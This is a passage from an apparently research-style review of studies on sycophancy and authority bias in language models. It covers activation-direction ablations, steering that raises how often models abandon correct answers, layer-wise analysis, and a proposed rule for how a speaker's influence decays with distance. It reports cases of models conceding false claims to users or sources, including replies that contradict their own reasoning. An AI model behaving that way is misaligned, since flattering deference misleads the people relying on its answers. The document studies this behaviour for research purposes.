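*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) makes the main case against a single process. It compares two sentences endorsing the same wrong answer, one citing a verified source and the other coming from a user who claimed to be an expert. The verified source overturned 45% to 88% of correct trivia answers in seven of eight models. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resisted both sentences. In most of the models, the user had less influence than the source.

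They then fitted two internal directions, which are patterns of activity that distinguish one kind of prompt from another. One was for endorsement by a source and the other for endorsement by a user. They removed each in turn while the model answered. The table shows the change in how often the model followed the wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | When a source endorsed it | When a user endorsed it |
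|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0 | −34 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the direction for one kind of speaker, user or source, mostly affected agreement with that kind of speaker. The effects were less clearly separated in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. Results for a fourth model, OLMo-2, were inconclusive.

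These results are more compatible with the pruning results than the two papers' titles suggest. The source and user directions were nearly parallel, and Kumar and Chopra suggest that both contain a shared signal that somebody has endorsed an answer, plus a small speaker-specific part. They fitted a direction using only sources and trivia, then added it during long conversations in which a user kept asserting something false. This raised the share of conversations in which GPT-OSS gave up its position from 39% to 91%, and the share for Qwen3.5 from 45% to 63%. A shared signal with a small speaker-specific part would explain why the pruned weights overlapped, but only partly.

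Wang and colleagues studied where in a model's processing a user's claim changes its answer. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and they estimated which answer Llama-3.1-8B would give if it stopped at each of its 32 layers. The estimates with and without the user's opinion were similar until about layer 16, but by layer 19 those with the opinion favored the user's answer. Copying the activity from a neutral prompt into a late layer reduced agreement with the user by 36%. Copying activity from a prompt with an opinion into a neutral one produced agreement with that opinion, even though it was not in the neutral prompt.

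*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports a similar split in the later layers of Qwen3-30B. In the early layers, agreement with a true claim and agreement with a false one had almost identical directions. By layer 25 the directions were nearly unrelated, and researchers could raise the rate of false agreement while barely changing the rate of true agreement. Since they used only questions the model could answer, the later direction for false agreement may partly represent that the claim is false. If so, the model was repeating a claim that its internal activity still marked as wrong, and it would be hard to say that it had changed its opinion. Similarly, in some conversations DeepSeek's written reasoning kept the correct fact while its reply conceded.

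### Adding the source to the distance rule

The distance rule could take account of the speaker by including a second factor. In the simplest version, a claim at distance $d$ from speaker $s$ moves the model's log-odds by

$$\text{shift}=a_s\,g(d),$$

where $a_s$ is the speaker's influence and $g$ is a curve that declines with distance. The approval explanation suggests a different form, in which the user gets a fixed bonus at every distance. The next table uses invented numbers in which a stranger's nearby claim is worth 2 and a user's is worth 3.

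| Rule | Speaker | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No discount, user bonus | Stranger | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| No discount, user bonus | User | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Discount times speaker's influence | Stranger | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Discount times speaker's influence | User | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Discount plus user bonus | Stranger | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Discount plus user bonus | User | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

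The three rules give the same results for nearby claims, where Shapira and colleagues ran their main tests, and differ only for more distant ones. As distance increases, the user's advantage over the stranger shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2 if the speaker's influence multiplies the discount, but the advantage stays at 1.0 if approval adds a bonus.

At present the source term would account for nearly all of what the model explains. Changing the speaker raised Sonnet 5's adoption of the same suggestions from 78% to 98%, and no study of speakers shows that $g$ is not flat. The arithmetic experiments did vary how unlikely a claim was, and they found the opposite of discounting in most models. They also found a lower prior weight for tool results than for user sentences, so the speaker changed the slope as well as the size of the shift. A single multiplier would not capture that. It also would not describe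 a Bayesian who doubts the source, because for that Bayesian more trust moves the point at which the discount begins.

A source term that can take any value for any speaker would also make the rule very hard to refute. Whenever a distant claim changed the model's answer, one could say that the speaker must have had a strong influence. To prevent this, an experimenter could estimate each speaker's influence from nearby claims, then use that estimate unchanged to predict the response to distant ones.

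The invented-instrument test could do this with few changes. The user would give the figures in some conversations, and a named stranger would give the same figures in others. The distances from the model's estimate would be the same, and the prompt would show the same record of past accuracy for both people. If the updating explanation is right, the two should have equal influence at every distance. If the user still had more influence, that would be evidence of deference to the user as such, and the size of the difference at each distance would show whether deference multiplies a discount or adds a bonus.
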